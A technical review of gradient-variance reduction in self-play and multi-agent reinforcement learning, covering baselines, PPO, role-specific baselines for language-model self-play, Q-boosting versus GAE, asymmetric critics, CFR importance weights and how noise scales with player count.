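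No constant baseline helps either, because the average squared sample with baseline $b$ is $(1+b^2)/4$, which is smallest at $b = 0$. Away from $p = 1/2$, the standard baseline, the expected return, slightly increases the variance. At $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$ the expected return is 0.12, but the constant that minimises the variance is −0.12. Using 0.12 raises the variance by about 4% compared with no baseline. The condition that Li, Zhang and colleagues assume fails here, because the rarer action has both a larger score and a different average return. The increase is small because the returns are nearly centred on zero, and baselines are most useful when returns are far from centred.

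### Reusing a batch: proximal policy optimization

The score-function formula averages over rollouts of the current policy. After one update the policy has changed, so plain REINFORCE discards its data and plays new games. Schulman and colleagues proposed a way to take several steps on each batch in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The method, PPO, has become one of the most popular in reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes one iteration as follows:

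1. Play a batch of games with the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. Estimate the advantage $\hat A$ of each action in the batch.
3. Take a series of gradient steps on the same data, adjusting both the policy and the critic that predicts returns.

In the third step, the policy maximises the average over the batch of

$$\min\Big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\Big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

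At the start $\rho = 1$, and the gradient is the advantage times the score, as in REINFORCE. As the policy moves away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the ratio $\rho$ reweights each action by how much more or less likely it has become. The clip function limits $\rho$ to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an old probability of 0.5 for heads, a sample in which heads had a positive advantage contributes no gradient once the new probability passes 0.6. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms makes the objective a pessimistic bound, so an action whose probability has moved too far in the wrong direction still gets a gradient that brings it back.

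The ratio $\rho$ needs no term for the opponent as long as the opponent's policy stays the same, because the opponent's action probabilities are then equal in the old and new rollouts and cancel. If the opponent is also learning, the old data no longer reflect its current policy, and $\rho$ does not correct for this.

PPO makes more updates from each batch, but the extra updates add no information about the opponent. In 100 rounds against $q = 0.51$, player 2 has about a 38% chance of showing heads fewer than 50 times. When that happens, every pass over the batch pushes player 1 toward tails, the wrong direction. Clipping limits how far these passes move the policy. PPO's standard advantage estimator, generalized advantage estimation, is a separate source of noise, and Fan and Farina show that this noise persists even with an exact critic.

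### One language model in both seats

In self-play, one model often plays both sides of a zero-sum game, with a prompt that gives its role. The opponent's probabilities then depend on $\theta$, so the derivation above no longer holds. Differentiating through both players would not help, because the two seats' returns sum to zero in every game, so changing $\theta$ cannot improve their average. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the standard solution, which treats each seat in turn as the learner and the other as a frozen copy of the model, then adds the two gradients.

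A careless implementation can still cancel the reward part of the gradient. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) analyses a model that writes one answer, which the trainer scores both as the row player's strategy and as the column player's. If the answer earns $r$ in one role, it earns $-r$ in the other. When the trainer normalises both scores in the same group, their mean is zero, so the same text receives equal and opposite gradient contributions. This happens in every batch, so playing more games would not help. Normalising each role's scores separately or using a separate copy of the policy for each role avoids the problem. It also doesn't arise in games where the model writes a different response for each role, because the contributions then apply to different text.

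In SPIRAL, a system of this kind, Liu and colleagues trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker game) and a simple negotiation game. An action is a complete response, including the model's written reasoning, and the only reward is 1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game. Every response by a player in a game receives the same advantage. Researchers often train large language models without a learned critic to save computation, and the baseline then has to come from the returns.

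The two roles in a game rarely have the same expected return. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player has an advantage. Suppose the first player wins 80% of games and loses the rest, for an average return of 0.6, while the second player averages −0.6. A baseline that averages over both roles stays at about zero, because every game contributes one +1 and one −1. The learner then raises the probability of most of what it wrote as the first player and lowers the probability of most of what it wrote as the second, regardless of how well it played.

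*Role-conditioned advantage estimation* (RAE), the remedy in SPIRAL, keeps a separate running average for each game $g$ and role $i$:

$$b_{g,i} \leftarrow \alpha\,b_{g,i} + (1-\alpha)\,G_i, \qquad \hat A_i = G_i - b_{g,i}.$$

Liu and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.95$, so each baseline reflects roughly the last 20 games. In the 80% example, the baselines settle near 0.6 and −0.6, so the first player's advantage is 0.4 for a win and −1.6 for a loss. The average squared advantage falls from 1 to 0.64, which cuts the gradient noise by about 36% if the size of the score is unrelated to the result. The reduction would be 81% if the first player won 95% of games, and zero if the roles were evenly matched.

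The order of the two steps is harmless, although it seems to violate the condition for an unbiased baseline because the running average already includes the return from which the learner subtracts it. Substituting one formula into the other shows that the advantage equals $\alpha$ times the difference between the return and the previous baseline, so the only effect is to shrink every update by 5%.

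Several later papers misdescribe what RAE corrects. *Stratagem* (2026), which reuses the method, and *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) both state that a single baseline for the two roles biases the gradient. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) makes the same claim about using raw rewards in a game where a "spy" sees less than the "civilians" do. By the proof above, a constant cannot bias the gradient, however badly it fits either role. A poor fit adds noise, which would average out over more games. PPO's clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so a poor baseline can shift the average update, but the gradient estimate itself remains unbiased.

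### How much the role-specific baseline matters

Liu and colleagues compared RAE with REINFORCE without a baseline. Without RAE, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and it began to answer with only a move. Accuracy fell from 35% to 12% on mathematics benchmarks and from 44% to 40% on general reasoning. The gradients spiked erratically and then dropped to nearly zero. With RAE, responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and accuracy on general reasoning rose from 40% to 47%.

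The experiment bears on the choice between one baseline and two, although it was not formally a comparison with a shared baseline. A shared average in a zero-sum game is close to zero, so using it as the baseline would have been nearly the same as using none. The experiment is weaker evidence about what caused the collapse. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the variance of the gradient, but they report response lengths, scores and gradient sizes, which don't separate the noise in a gradient from its signal.

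Yuan and colleagues made a more direct comparison and found smaller and less consistent effects. They trained models on single games, using either a separate average for each role or one average shared across roles. The table shows the models' normalised returns against strong opponents when moving first and when moving second. They did not train on Leduc hold'em.

| Trained on | Tested on | Separate averages | Common average |
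|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 82.7 / 31.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Leduc hold'em | 58.4 / 27.7 | 51.0 / 49.9 |
| Kuhn poker | Kuhn poker | 79.0 / 22.5 | 75.4 / 19.6 |
| Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em | 63.9 / 62.1 | 35.7 / 21.5 |

With a common average, the model trained on Kuhn poker did much worse at Leduc hold'em, but the tic-tac-toe model did better in two of the four figures. These results have no error margins. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which both players receive the same reward, separate averages raised the score on the training game only from 52.5 to 55.6. Yuan and colleagues conclude that separating the roles is critical only when their returns differ, as the variance formula predicts.

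Cooperative systems can have the same problem if their agents take part in different games. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trained teams in which one agent checks whether more evidence is needed, another searches and a third answers. All three share one reward, but the search agent is active only in some rollouts, so the average reward when it acts can differ from the overall average. With common normalisation, the mean squared gradient for agent $k$ is proportional to

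$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

apart from a correction that is usually small. Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance of the reward over that agent's actions, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the overall figures. Normalising each agent separately sets this factor to 1. In the most dramatic case, three separate 7-billion-parameter models trained with common normalisation learned to stop calling the search agent, and they averaged 28.0% on question-answering benchmarks. Separate normalisation raised this to 43.8%. When one model played all three parts, the improvement was only from 41.5% to 42.5%.

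A baseline can also reduce the variance caused by luck that rollouts share. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that comparing only rollouts with the same environment randomness, like duplicate deals in poker, reduced variance and improved learning in a complex communication game. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison in a game where one model writes questions as the "Challenger" and answers them as the "Solver". Each answer's baseline is the average reward for answers to the same question, so a hard question does not count against the Solver. The Challenger's baseline is an average over questions. Baselines like the Solver's, which depend on another player's action, are more important in games with many players.

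### When every game ends the same way

Wang and colleagues describe a failure that a better baseline cannot fix. In open-ended language games, self-play often settles into a pattern where nearly every game has the same result. The running-average baseline approaches that result, so the advantages go to zero and learning stops. They write that the baseline's convergence makes the gradient vanish, but the exact gradient would vanish too. If the return is always $c$, the expected gradient is $c$ times the expected score function, which is zero. Without a baseline, the parameters would keep changing, but only at random.

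DEPT keeps a fast and a slow running average for each role. When the two agree and the results have little variety, it raises the baseline for games with the most common result and lowers it for the rest. This baseline depends on the outcome of the game being scored, so the proof that a baseline adds no bias no longer applies. Algebraically, the change is equivalent to a bonus for any uncommon result, even a loss. DEPT therefore deliberately changes the objective to encourage exploration.

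In tests against three commercial models, this worked better than SPIRAL's method. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with DEPT won 56.7% of games of *Don't Say It*, in which each player tries to make the other say a secret word, compared with 45.9% for SPIRAL. In a negotiation game, DEPT won 32.4% and SPIRAL won 16.8%.

### Baselines for hundreds of games

A running average for each game and role stays current only if that combination comes up often in training. This was easy with SPIRAL's three games. Li, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write 26 more, and their full collection has 336 variants. A training run plays most of these only a few times, so by the time a variant comes up again, its stored average describes an older policy.

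Their alternative, CRAB, plays each sampled variant five times and combines two estimates of the expected return:

$$b = \frac{K\,\bar y + \kappa\, m}{K + \kappa}.$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average result of the $K$ other games in the batch with the same rules and seat, and $m$ is a prediction from the variant's rules, its size and the seat, fitted to earlier batches. The average reflects the current policy but is noisy, while the prediction is steadier but lags behind the policy. With $K = 4$ and $\kappa = 4$, they have equal weight. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how good the current position is for the player. None of these quantities depends on the action being scored, so the gradient stays unbiased.

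Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the error of the combined baseline by freezing a partly trained model and playing 1,500 games with it in 96 batches. The mean squared error was 0.240 for the batch average alone, 0.129 for the prediction alone and 0.096 for the combination.

The effect on the gradient is much smaller than these figures suggest, because the variance of the returns was 0.92. By the variance formula, replacing the batch average with the combination reduces the noise from about 1.16 to 1.02, or 12%. A perfect estimate of the expected return would reduce it by another 9%.

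CRAB nevertheless did better than RAE on all four models. Both methods started from the same checkpoint of Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 62.5% on 13 reasoning benchmarks. RAE raised the average to 62.7% and CRAB raised it to 64.9%. On the other three models, CRAB led by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and on two of them RAE ended below its starting point. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the combined baseline, because CRAB also includes the position estimate. The benchmarks also measure general reasoning after training on games, which is only indirect evidence about gradient noise.

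## Gradient noise that remains with an exact value function

A baseline removes the predictable part of the return but leaves the return's variance. Some of that variance is unrelated to the action the learner is scoring, because it comes from moves the players make later in the game. A critic can remove part of it by replacing the later play with a forecast. But the standard way of doing this reintroduces some of the noise, even if every forecast is exactly right.

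### Generalized advantage estimation

Let $V(s)$ be a critic's forecast of a player's return from state $s$. The *temporal-difference residual* measures how much one step of play changes that forecast:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If a move earns no immediate reward but raises the forecast from 0.2 to 0.5, and $\gamma = 1$, the residual is 0.3. This is a rough estimate of the move's advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed adding the residuals of later steps with shrinking weights:

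$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ trades bias against variance. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the first residual, so it has little noise, but any error in the critic's value estimate for the next state enters the gradient directly. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the observed return minus $V(s_t)$. This is the ordinary baseline estimator, which is unbiased for any critic but has all the noise of the later play.

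Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem because more samples cannot reduce it. In their tests on simulated robots and a pole-balancing task, $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and $\lambda = 0$ did poorly because of bias.

### Why later random actions add noise

Fan and Farina argue that GAE has a particular weakness in self-play with hidden information. Their argument has four steps.

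1. Equilibrium policies stay random. A single agent randomises mainly to explore, and can stop once it has learned. A poker player who stops randomising becomes exploitable.
2. The actions in the random mix differ in value. At equilibrium, a player who mixes two actions expects the same return from both, given what that player knows. But the critic's input includes the hidden information, and in any particular state one of the two is usually better.
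3. If the critic is exact, the residual at each later step equals the advantage of the action taken there. It averages zero, but it is rarely zero in a given game.
4. GAE adds these later residuals to the estimate for the current action.

The noise therefore persists with an exact state-value critic. Its variance is

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} (\gamma\lambda)^{2k}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})^2\big],$$

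where $A$ is the true advantage for the player whose action the learner is scoring. There are no cross terms because each later advantage averages zero given everything that came before it. The formula treats chance as one more player, so that an action fully determines the next state.

Matching pennies shows the effect if the players move in sequence and player 2 cannot see player 1's coin. At equilibrium both play heads half the time. Player 1's expected return is 0 before and after choosing either side, so the true advantage of player 1's move and the first TD residual are both 0. Player 2's move then decides the game and produces a residual of +1 or −1 with equal probability. With $\gamma = 1$, GAE multiplies this residual by $\lambda$, so its estimate of player 1's advantage is $+\lambda$ or $-\lambda$, with variance $\lambda^2$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the variance is about 0.90, close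 to the return's variance of 1.

If player 2 could see the coin, they would always choose the mismatch. An exact critic would already predict −1 after player 1's move, so the second residual would be zero.

Setting $\lambda = 0$ would also remove the noise, but this is safe only because the critic in the example is exact. Real critics make errors, so practitioners keep $\lambda$ close to 1 and accept the noise.

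### Q-boosting

Fan and Farina's alternative, *Q-boosting*, replaces the state-value critic with an action-value critic $Q_i(s,a)$, which predicts player $i$'s return after any action in any state, including actions by opponents and chance.

1. In each state, average the critic's forecasts over the acting player's policy: $\bar V_i(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q_i(s,a)$.
2. At each step, compute a residual that starts from the value of the action taken rather than the value of the state: $\delta_t^+ = r_t + \gamma \bar V_i(s_{t+1}) - Q_i(s_t,a_t)$.
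3. Estimate the advantage as

$$\hat A_t^{\text{boost}} = Q_i(s_t,a_t) - \bar V_i(s_t) + \sum_{l \ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta^+_{t+l}.$$

4. Train the critic toward $Q_i(s_t,a_t)$ plus the same weighted sum of residuals.

With an exact critic, every residual is zero and the estimate equals the true advantage for any $\lambda$. In the matching pennies example, the estimate for player 1's move is always 0.

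Collecting terms at $\lambda = 1$ shows why an inaccurate critic does not bias the gradient:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{boost}} = G_t - \bar V_i(s_t) - \sum_{u>t}\gamma^{u-t}\big[Q_i(s_u,a_u) - \bar V_i(s_u)\big],$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward. The first two terms are the return minus a baseline. Each term in the sum is the same kind of correction that AIVAT applies to poker results, and under the same conditions it averages zero however bad the forecasts are. Cheng, Yan and Boots (2019), in *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods*, derived the same corrections for later steps in single-agent problems.

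In matching pennies at $q = 0.6$, the plain estimator needs 2,400 games for a 10% standard error, while Q-boosting with an exact critic returns the exact gradient from every game. However, the learner must first play games to train the critic.

The method also needs more information than a strictly model-free learner has. It uses every player's action probabilities, which a trainer has in self-play but not when the opponent is a commercial model behind an API. Fan and Farina also use the probabilities of chance events such as card deals. Without those, a learner could still correct for the players' actions, but the noise from chance would remain, as it does in the method of Cheng and colleagues.

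### How accurate the critic must be

A poor critic causes no bias at $\lambda = 1$, but it can add noise. Fan and Farina prove that Q-boosting has a lower mean squared error than GAE with an *exact* state-value critic if the action-value critic's largest error is below

$$\xi = \frac{\sqrt{\Gamma}}{(1+\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}(\gamma\lambda)^k}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the variance that later actions add to GAE, and $L$ is the number of steps left in the game. The matching pennies example with $\lambda = 1$ has $\Gamma = 1$ and $L = 2$, so the threshold is 1/4 for payoffs of ±1.

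This condition is strict for long games. If every later action contributes the same variance and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the threshold shrinks as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so making a game four times as long halves the allowed error. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the threshold levels off at about 8% of the standard deviation that a single action contributes.

But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, because the proof assumes all the critic's errors add up in the worst way. Suppose the critic in matching pennies forecasts +0.5 and −0.5 for the final outcomes instead of +1 and −1. Its error is twice the threshold, yet the estimates for player 1 are ±0.5 with a variance of 0.25, compared with 1 for GAE. A critic that forecasts the correct values with their signs reversed would give estimates of ±2 and a variance of 4.

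### Exploitability in mid-sized games

Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization (VRPO) is PPO with Q-boosting in place of GAE. It sets $\lambda = 0.95$, which permits some bias, and penalises policies for deviating from uniformly random play. Fan and Farina compared it with four policy gradient methods: MAPPO, which uses PPO with a state-value critic that has access to hidden information; independent PPO (IPPO), in which each player's critic uses only that player's observations; magnetic mirror descent (MMD); and phasic policy gradient (PPG).

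The test games had 23 to 52 million information sets, few enough to compute exploitability exactly. In phantom tic-tac-toe and 3×3 dark hex, players cannot see each other's pieces and lose a turn if they try an occupied cell. In liar's dice, each player rolls two hidden five-sided dice and makes claims about the total. Each training run used about 4.1 million games, and Fan and Farina repeated each setting with five random seeds.

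VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than every baseline's in all three games, and each training iteration took 4% to 7% longer. The paper's additional experiments make it less clear that Q-boosting caused the whole improvement. The table shows exploitability with payoffs of ±1; lower is better.

| Game | $\lambda = 0.95$: VRPO / MAPPO | $\lambda = 0$: VRPO / MAPPO | Best penalty for each method: VRPO / best baseline |
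|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hex | 0.079 / 0.125 | 0.080 / 0.106 | 0.086 / 0.095 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.090 / 0.117 | 0.090 / 0.106 | 0.089 / 0.103 |
| Liar's dice | 0.092 / 0.117 | 0.092 / 0.104 | 0.099 / 0.102 |

At $\lambda = 0$, Q-boosting reduces to $r_t + \gamma\bar V_i(s_{t+1}) - \bar V_i(s_t)$, the same one-step formula as GAE, and neither estimate contains noise from later actions. About half of VRPO's lead over MAPPO remains at this setting, so that half probably comes from how VRPO trains its critic. MAPPO does best at $\lambda = 0$ in all three games, which supports the claim that noise from later actions hurts it at higher $\lambda$.

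The last column shows each method at its own best penalty strength. VRPO still has the lowest exploitability, but by only 3% to 14%, and none of the three gaps exceeds two standard errors. This comparison somewhat favours the baselines, since it takes the best of 16 results for them and the best of four for VRPO. VRPO is also more sensitive to the penalty strength. At the weakest setting, it was more exploitable than every baseline in all three games.

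### Dou Dizhu and no-limit poker

Dou Dizhu is a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, plays against two peasants. Fan and Farina trained VRPO for about 2.65 billion steps, which took 55 hours on four consumer graphics cards. They played it against PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program, which had been trained with MAPPO for 2.5 billion steps. Over 100,000 duplicate deals, VRPO won by an average of 0.152 points, with a standard error of 0.004. The basic stake is two points for the landlord and one for each peasant. VRPO overtook PerfectDou after about 40% of the number of training steps PerfectDou used. These results are clear evidence that VRPO is the stronger player, but weaker evidence about the estimator, because the programs also differ in their rewards and in how they encode the game.

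In heads-up no-limit hold'em with stacks of 200 big blinds, VRPO trained on about 330 million hands, and its advantage estimates had a much smaller standard deviation during training than those of IPPO and MAPPO. It then played a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program, and won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand. If the margin is one standard error, as in the Dou Dizhu results, the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 70. Fan and Farina do not call this a decisive win, but they point out that VRPO used no search during play and no preset list of raise sizes. Because they knew VRPO's strategy, they could have used AIVAT to narrow the interval.

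### A critic with access to hidden information

Only the critic uses the hidden cards, and the trainer discards it after training, so the final program does not use them. Still, the policy might learn the wrong thing from a critic that uses information the policy cannot.

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can happen in cooperative games if the critic's only input is the current state. A player's later moves depend on what the player remembers, which the current state may not include, and the resulting bias can be arbitrarily large. A critic that uses both the state and the players' histories avoids this bias, and Fan and Farina's critic takes in every player's observation history. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that a critic can use any privileged signal that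 depends on the state without biasing the gradient. In their experiments, well-chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) supports such critics, when they are linear, with an analysis of convergence speed.

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, with exact critics, access to other players' information never lowers the variance of the policy gradient and can raise it. In one of its examples, a player guesses a random bit that only the other player can see, earning $r$ for a correct guess and $-r$ for a wrong one. A critic without access to the bit correctly values every guess at 0, while a critic with access values each guess at $r$ or $-r$, which adds a variance of $r^2$ to the values that the guesser cannot reduce.

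Player 2 in sequential matching pennies is in the same position. Once player 1 has played heads, tails is worth +1 to player 2 and heads is worth −1. Q-boosting and GAE both give player 2 exactly these advantages, but given what player 2 knows, both actions have an advantage of 0. Q-boosting therefore removes all the noise from player 1's gradient but none from player 2's. Fan and Farina's theorem does not count this remaining noise, because it measures error against the advantage in the full state.

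A critic restricted to player 2's own observations would remove this noise, but such critics are harder to train because their targets vary with everything the player cannot see. In practice, the reduction in noise and the added training difficulty often roughly cancel. Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference between types of critic on most of their benchmarks. In Fan and Farina's tests at $\lambda = 0.95$, MAPPO was less exploitable than IPPO in two games and more exploitable in the third.

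### Learning action values and averaging over many actions

An action-value critic has more to learn than a state-value critic because it must predict a value for every action. Schulman and colleagues preferred state values for this reason, and they also expected that using $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ directly as the advantage would cause too much bias. Q-boosting largely avoids this bias because its residuals correct the critic's predictions using what happened in the game.

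Similar methods have failed before because of the first problem. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) examined methods that use an action-value critic to reduce the noise from the current action. On simulated robot tasks, the learned critics reduced variance no more than ordinary state baselines, because errors in the critics outweighed the possible gain. The improvements in earlier papers came from implementation details that introduced bias.

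These methods did not correct for later actions, and Tucker and colleagues found that with plain returns, what happened after the current action contributed most of the variance. Cheng and colleagues corrected for later actions as well and learned faster on a pole-balancing task, with a larger advantage in longer episodes. But they trained their value function on plentiful data from an approximate simulator, which made it easier to learn. VRPO is a harder test because its critic learns from the same games as the policy. Training the critic more per iteration made VRPO's results more stable.

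Averaging over actions takes little computation only if there are few of them. Dou Dizhu has up to 27,472 possible moves, so Fan and Farina split each move into smaller choices with at most 35 options each, such as the type of combination, then its length, then any extra cards. In poker, they build a raise one digit at a time, with at most 16 options per step. Splitting moves makes the game longer, up to 177 steps in Dou Dizhu. Cheng and colleagues had a task with continuous actions, so they sampled 1,000 actions from the policy and averaged the critic's predictions, which takes computation but no extra play. Either approach is harder to apply to language models when a complete written response counts as one action.

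### Importance weights in counterfactual regret minimization

Noise is a larger problem for a different family of methods, *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which is the basis of the strongest poker programs. For each action at each information set, CFR keeps a running total, called the *regret*, of how much more the player would have earned by choosing that action. The player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy over all iterations approaches a Nash equilibrium.

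Exact CFR traverses the whole game tree. Its model-free version, *outcome sampling*, plays one game at a time and has to compensate for visiting some information sets less often than others. If a game passes through position $h$ and ends at $z$ with payoff $u_i(z)$, the estimated value at $h$ is

$$\hat v_i = \frac{1}{\eta_{\tilde\pi_i}(h)}\cdot\frac{\eta_{\pi_i}(h,z)}{\eta_{\tilde\pi_i}(h,z)}\,u_i(z).$$

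Here $\eta(h)$ is the product of the player's own action probabilities on the way to $h$, and $\eta(h,z)$ is the product from $h$ to $z$. The subscript $\tilde\pi_i$ refers to the policy that generated the game and $\pi_i$ to the policy under evaluation. These *importance weights* keep the estimate unbiased, but they can be very large. A player who chooses uniformly among three actions ten times plays any particular sequence in one game out of 59,049 on average. The estimate for that sequence is about 59,049 times the payoff in games that reach it and zero in all others, so with a payoff of 1 its variance is 59,048.

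Policy gradient methods do not need the first weight, because each decision already contributes to the gradient in proportion to how often the policy reaches it.

*ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) removes both weights from CFR. While updating a player, it samples that player's actions from a distribution, usually uniform, that stays fixed throughout training. Leaving out the first weight then multiplies all the regrets at an information set by the same constant, which does not affect the player's choices because they depend only on the regrets' proportions. ESCHER removes the second weight by using a critic with access to the full history to estimate each regret as $Q_i(h,a) - V_i(h)$, much as Q-boosting does.

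In phantom tic-tac-toe, the variance of the regret estimates was 0.26 for ESCHER and 46 million for DREAM, an earlier method that uses a critic but keeps the importance weights. Adding only the weights back to ESCHER raised its variance to 14 million. These variance ratios are not ratios of games needed, because dividing by a small probability enlarges the average of the estimates as well as their spread. Removing the weights helps in practice because the neural network no longer has to fit a few very large targets. In dark chess, where players see only part of the board, ESCHER won over 90% of its matches against DREAM and against neural fictitious self-play, which trains against an average of past policies.

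Rudolph and colleagues carried out more than 7,000 training runs on five games, measuring exploitability exactly, and found that ESCHER did not outperform the ordinary policy gradient methods PPO, PPG or MMD. They suggest the cause is ESCHER's uniform sampling, which removes the importance weights. A player who moves at random rarely reaches the positions that matter when good players meet, so the low-variance estimates tend to be for positions that matter less.

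## How gradient noise grows with the number of players

In matching pennies, all the noise in player 1's gradient comes from one opponent. More players bring more sources of noise, and two results are standard references for how much harder this makes learning. Kuba and colleagues prove that one measure of the extra variance grows at most linearly with the number of players, $N$. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, argue that the chance of a step in the right direction can fall exponentially with $N$. The results are compatible because Kuba and colleagues bound the size of the noise, while Lowe and colleagues compare the noise with the gradient, which can also shrink as players join.

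### A game where noise grows linearly

Suppose each of $N$ players chooses $+1$ or $-1$, and everyone receives the sum of all the choices. Each player uses the sigmoid policy from the matching pennies example at even odds, so the score is $a_i/2$, where $a_i$ is the player's choice. One game gives player $i$ the gradient sample

$$\frac{a_i}{2}\Big(a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\Big) = \frac12 + \frac{a_i}{2}\sum_{j\neq i} a_j.$$

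The first term, 1/2, is the exact gradient. The second is noise with mean zero and variance $(N-1)/4$, so each new player adds 1/4 to the variance. With ten players the variance is 2.25, nine times the squared gradient. Averaging over nine games therefore reduces the standard error to the size of the gradient, and reducing it to 10% of the gradient takes 900 games.

A critic that averages over the other players' choices would remove this noise. Those choices average to zero, so the critic would assign a value of 1 to the action $+1$ and a value of −1 to the action $-1$, and every gradient sample would equal 1/2.

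### The linear bound

Kuba and colleagues compare these two kinds of critic in general. The *joint-action critic* estimates player $i$'s action value for the joint action, $Q(s,a)$, and the *own-action critic* estimates the value of player $i$'s action alone, $Q_i(s,a_i)$. Both give the correct gradient on average, but the joint-action critic's value depends on the actions the other players happened to take.

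Their analysis starts by dividing the joint advantage among the players. Imagine revealing the actions one player at a time and updating the expected return after each. If $Q(s,a_1,\dots,a_j)$ is the expected return once the first $j$ players have revealed their actions, then

$$Q(s,a)-V(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[Q(s,a_1,\dots,a_j) - Q(s,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})\big].$$

Before any actions are revealed, the expected return is $V(s)$, and the intermediate values cancel when the changes are summed. In matching pennies with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$, player 1's expected return starts at 0.12. It rises to 0.2 when player 1 reveals heads, then falls to −1 when player 2 reveals tails. The changes of 0.08 and −1.2 add up to the joint advantage, −1.12.

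Each change has mean zero given the earlier actions, so the variances of the changes add with no cross terms. Kuba and colleagues bound each variance using the player's *local advantage*, which is how much better the chosen action is than that player's average action when everyone else's actions stay fixed. Each change is the local advantage averaged over the possible actions of the players who have yet to reveal theirs, and averaging cannot increase variance, so the change varies no more than the local advantage does.

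This leads to the theorem:

$$\mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{joint}}]-\mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{own}}] \;\le\; \frac{B^2}{1-\gamma^2}\sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon_j^2 \;\le\; (N-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Here $g_{\text{joint}}$ and $g_{\text{own}}$ are player $i$'s gradient estimates with the two critics. $B$ is the maximum length of player $i$'s score, $\epsilon_j$ is the largest absolute local advantage of player $j$, $\epsilon$ is the largest of the $\epsilon_j$, and $\gamma$ must be below 1. The proof has four steps.

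1. Fix a state. The two estimates have the same average, so their variances differ by the average of the squared score length times $(Q(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_i))^2$.
2. Replace the score length with its maximum, $B$.
3. What remains is the variance that the other players' actions cause. By the decomposition, it is at most $\sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon_j^2$.
4. Add up the time steps. Step $t$ has weight $\gamma^{2t}$, and these weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma^2)$.

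In the fourth step, Kuba and colleagues add the variances of different time steps but leave out the covariances between them. These covariances need not be zero, because the other players' actions affect later states. The bound is therefore better justified for one-step games than for long ones.

In the game of sums, $B = 1/2$, every $\epsilon_j = 1$ and there is only one step, so the bound is $(N-1)/4$. The extra variance equals this bound, so linear growth can occur. The proof does not assume that players share a reward, so the bound also covers competitive games if $Q$ refers to player $i$'s own return.

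### When the gradient shrinks faster than the noise

Lowe and colleagues work with a different game, in which $N$ players each choose 0 or 1 at even odds. Everyone receives 1 if all of them choose 1, and nothing otherwise. With the sigmoid policy, a player's gradient sample is 1/2 if all choose 1, which has probability $2^{-N}$, and 0 in every other case. The gradient is therefore $2^{-(N+1)}$, the variance is $(2^{-N}-4^{-N})/4$, and

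$$\frac{\text{gradient}^2}{\text{variance}} = \frac{1}{2^N-1}.$$

Averaging $n$ games multiplies this ratio by $n$. The last column of the table gives the number of games that brings it to one.

| Players | Gradient | Variance of one sample | Games for a ratio of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.047 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.0076 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 0.00000048 | 0.00000024 | about 1 million |

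The variance of the gradient estimate falls as the number of players grows, but the squared gradient falls much faster. With ten players, it takes about 1,000 games to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of one and about 100,000 to reduce the standard error to 10% of the gradient.

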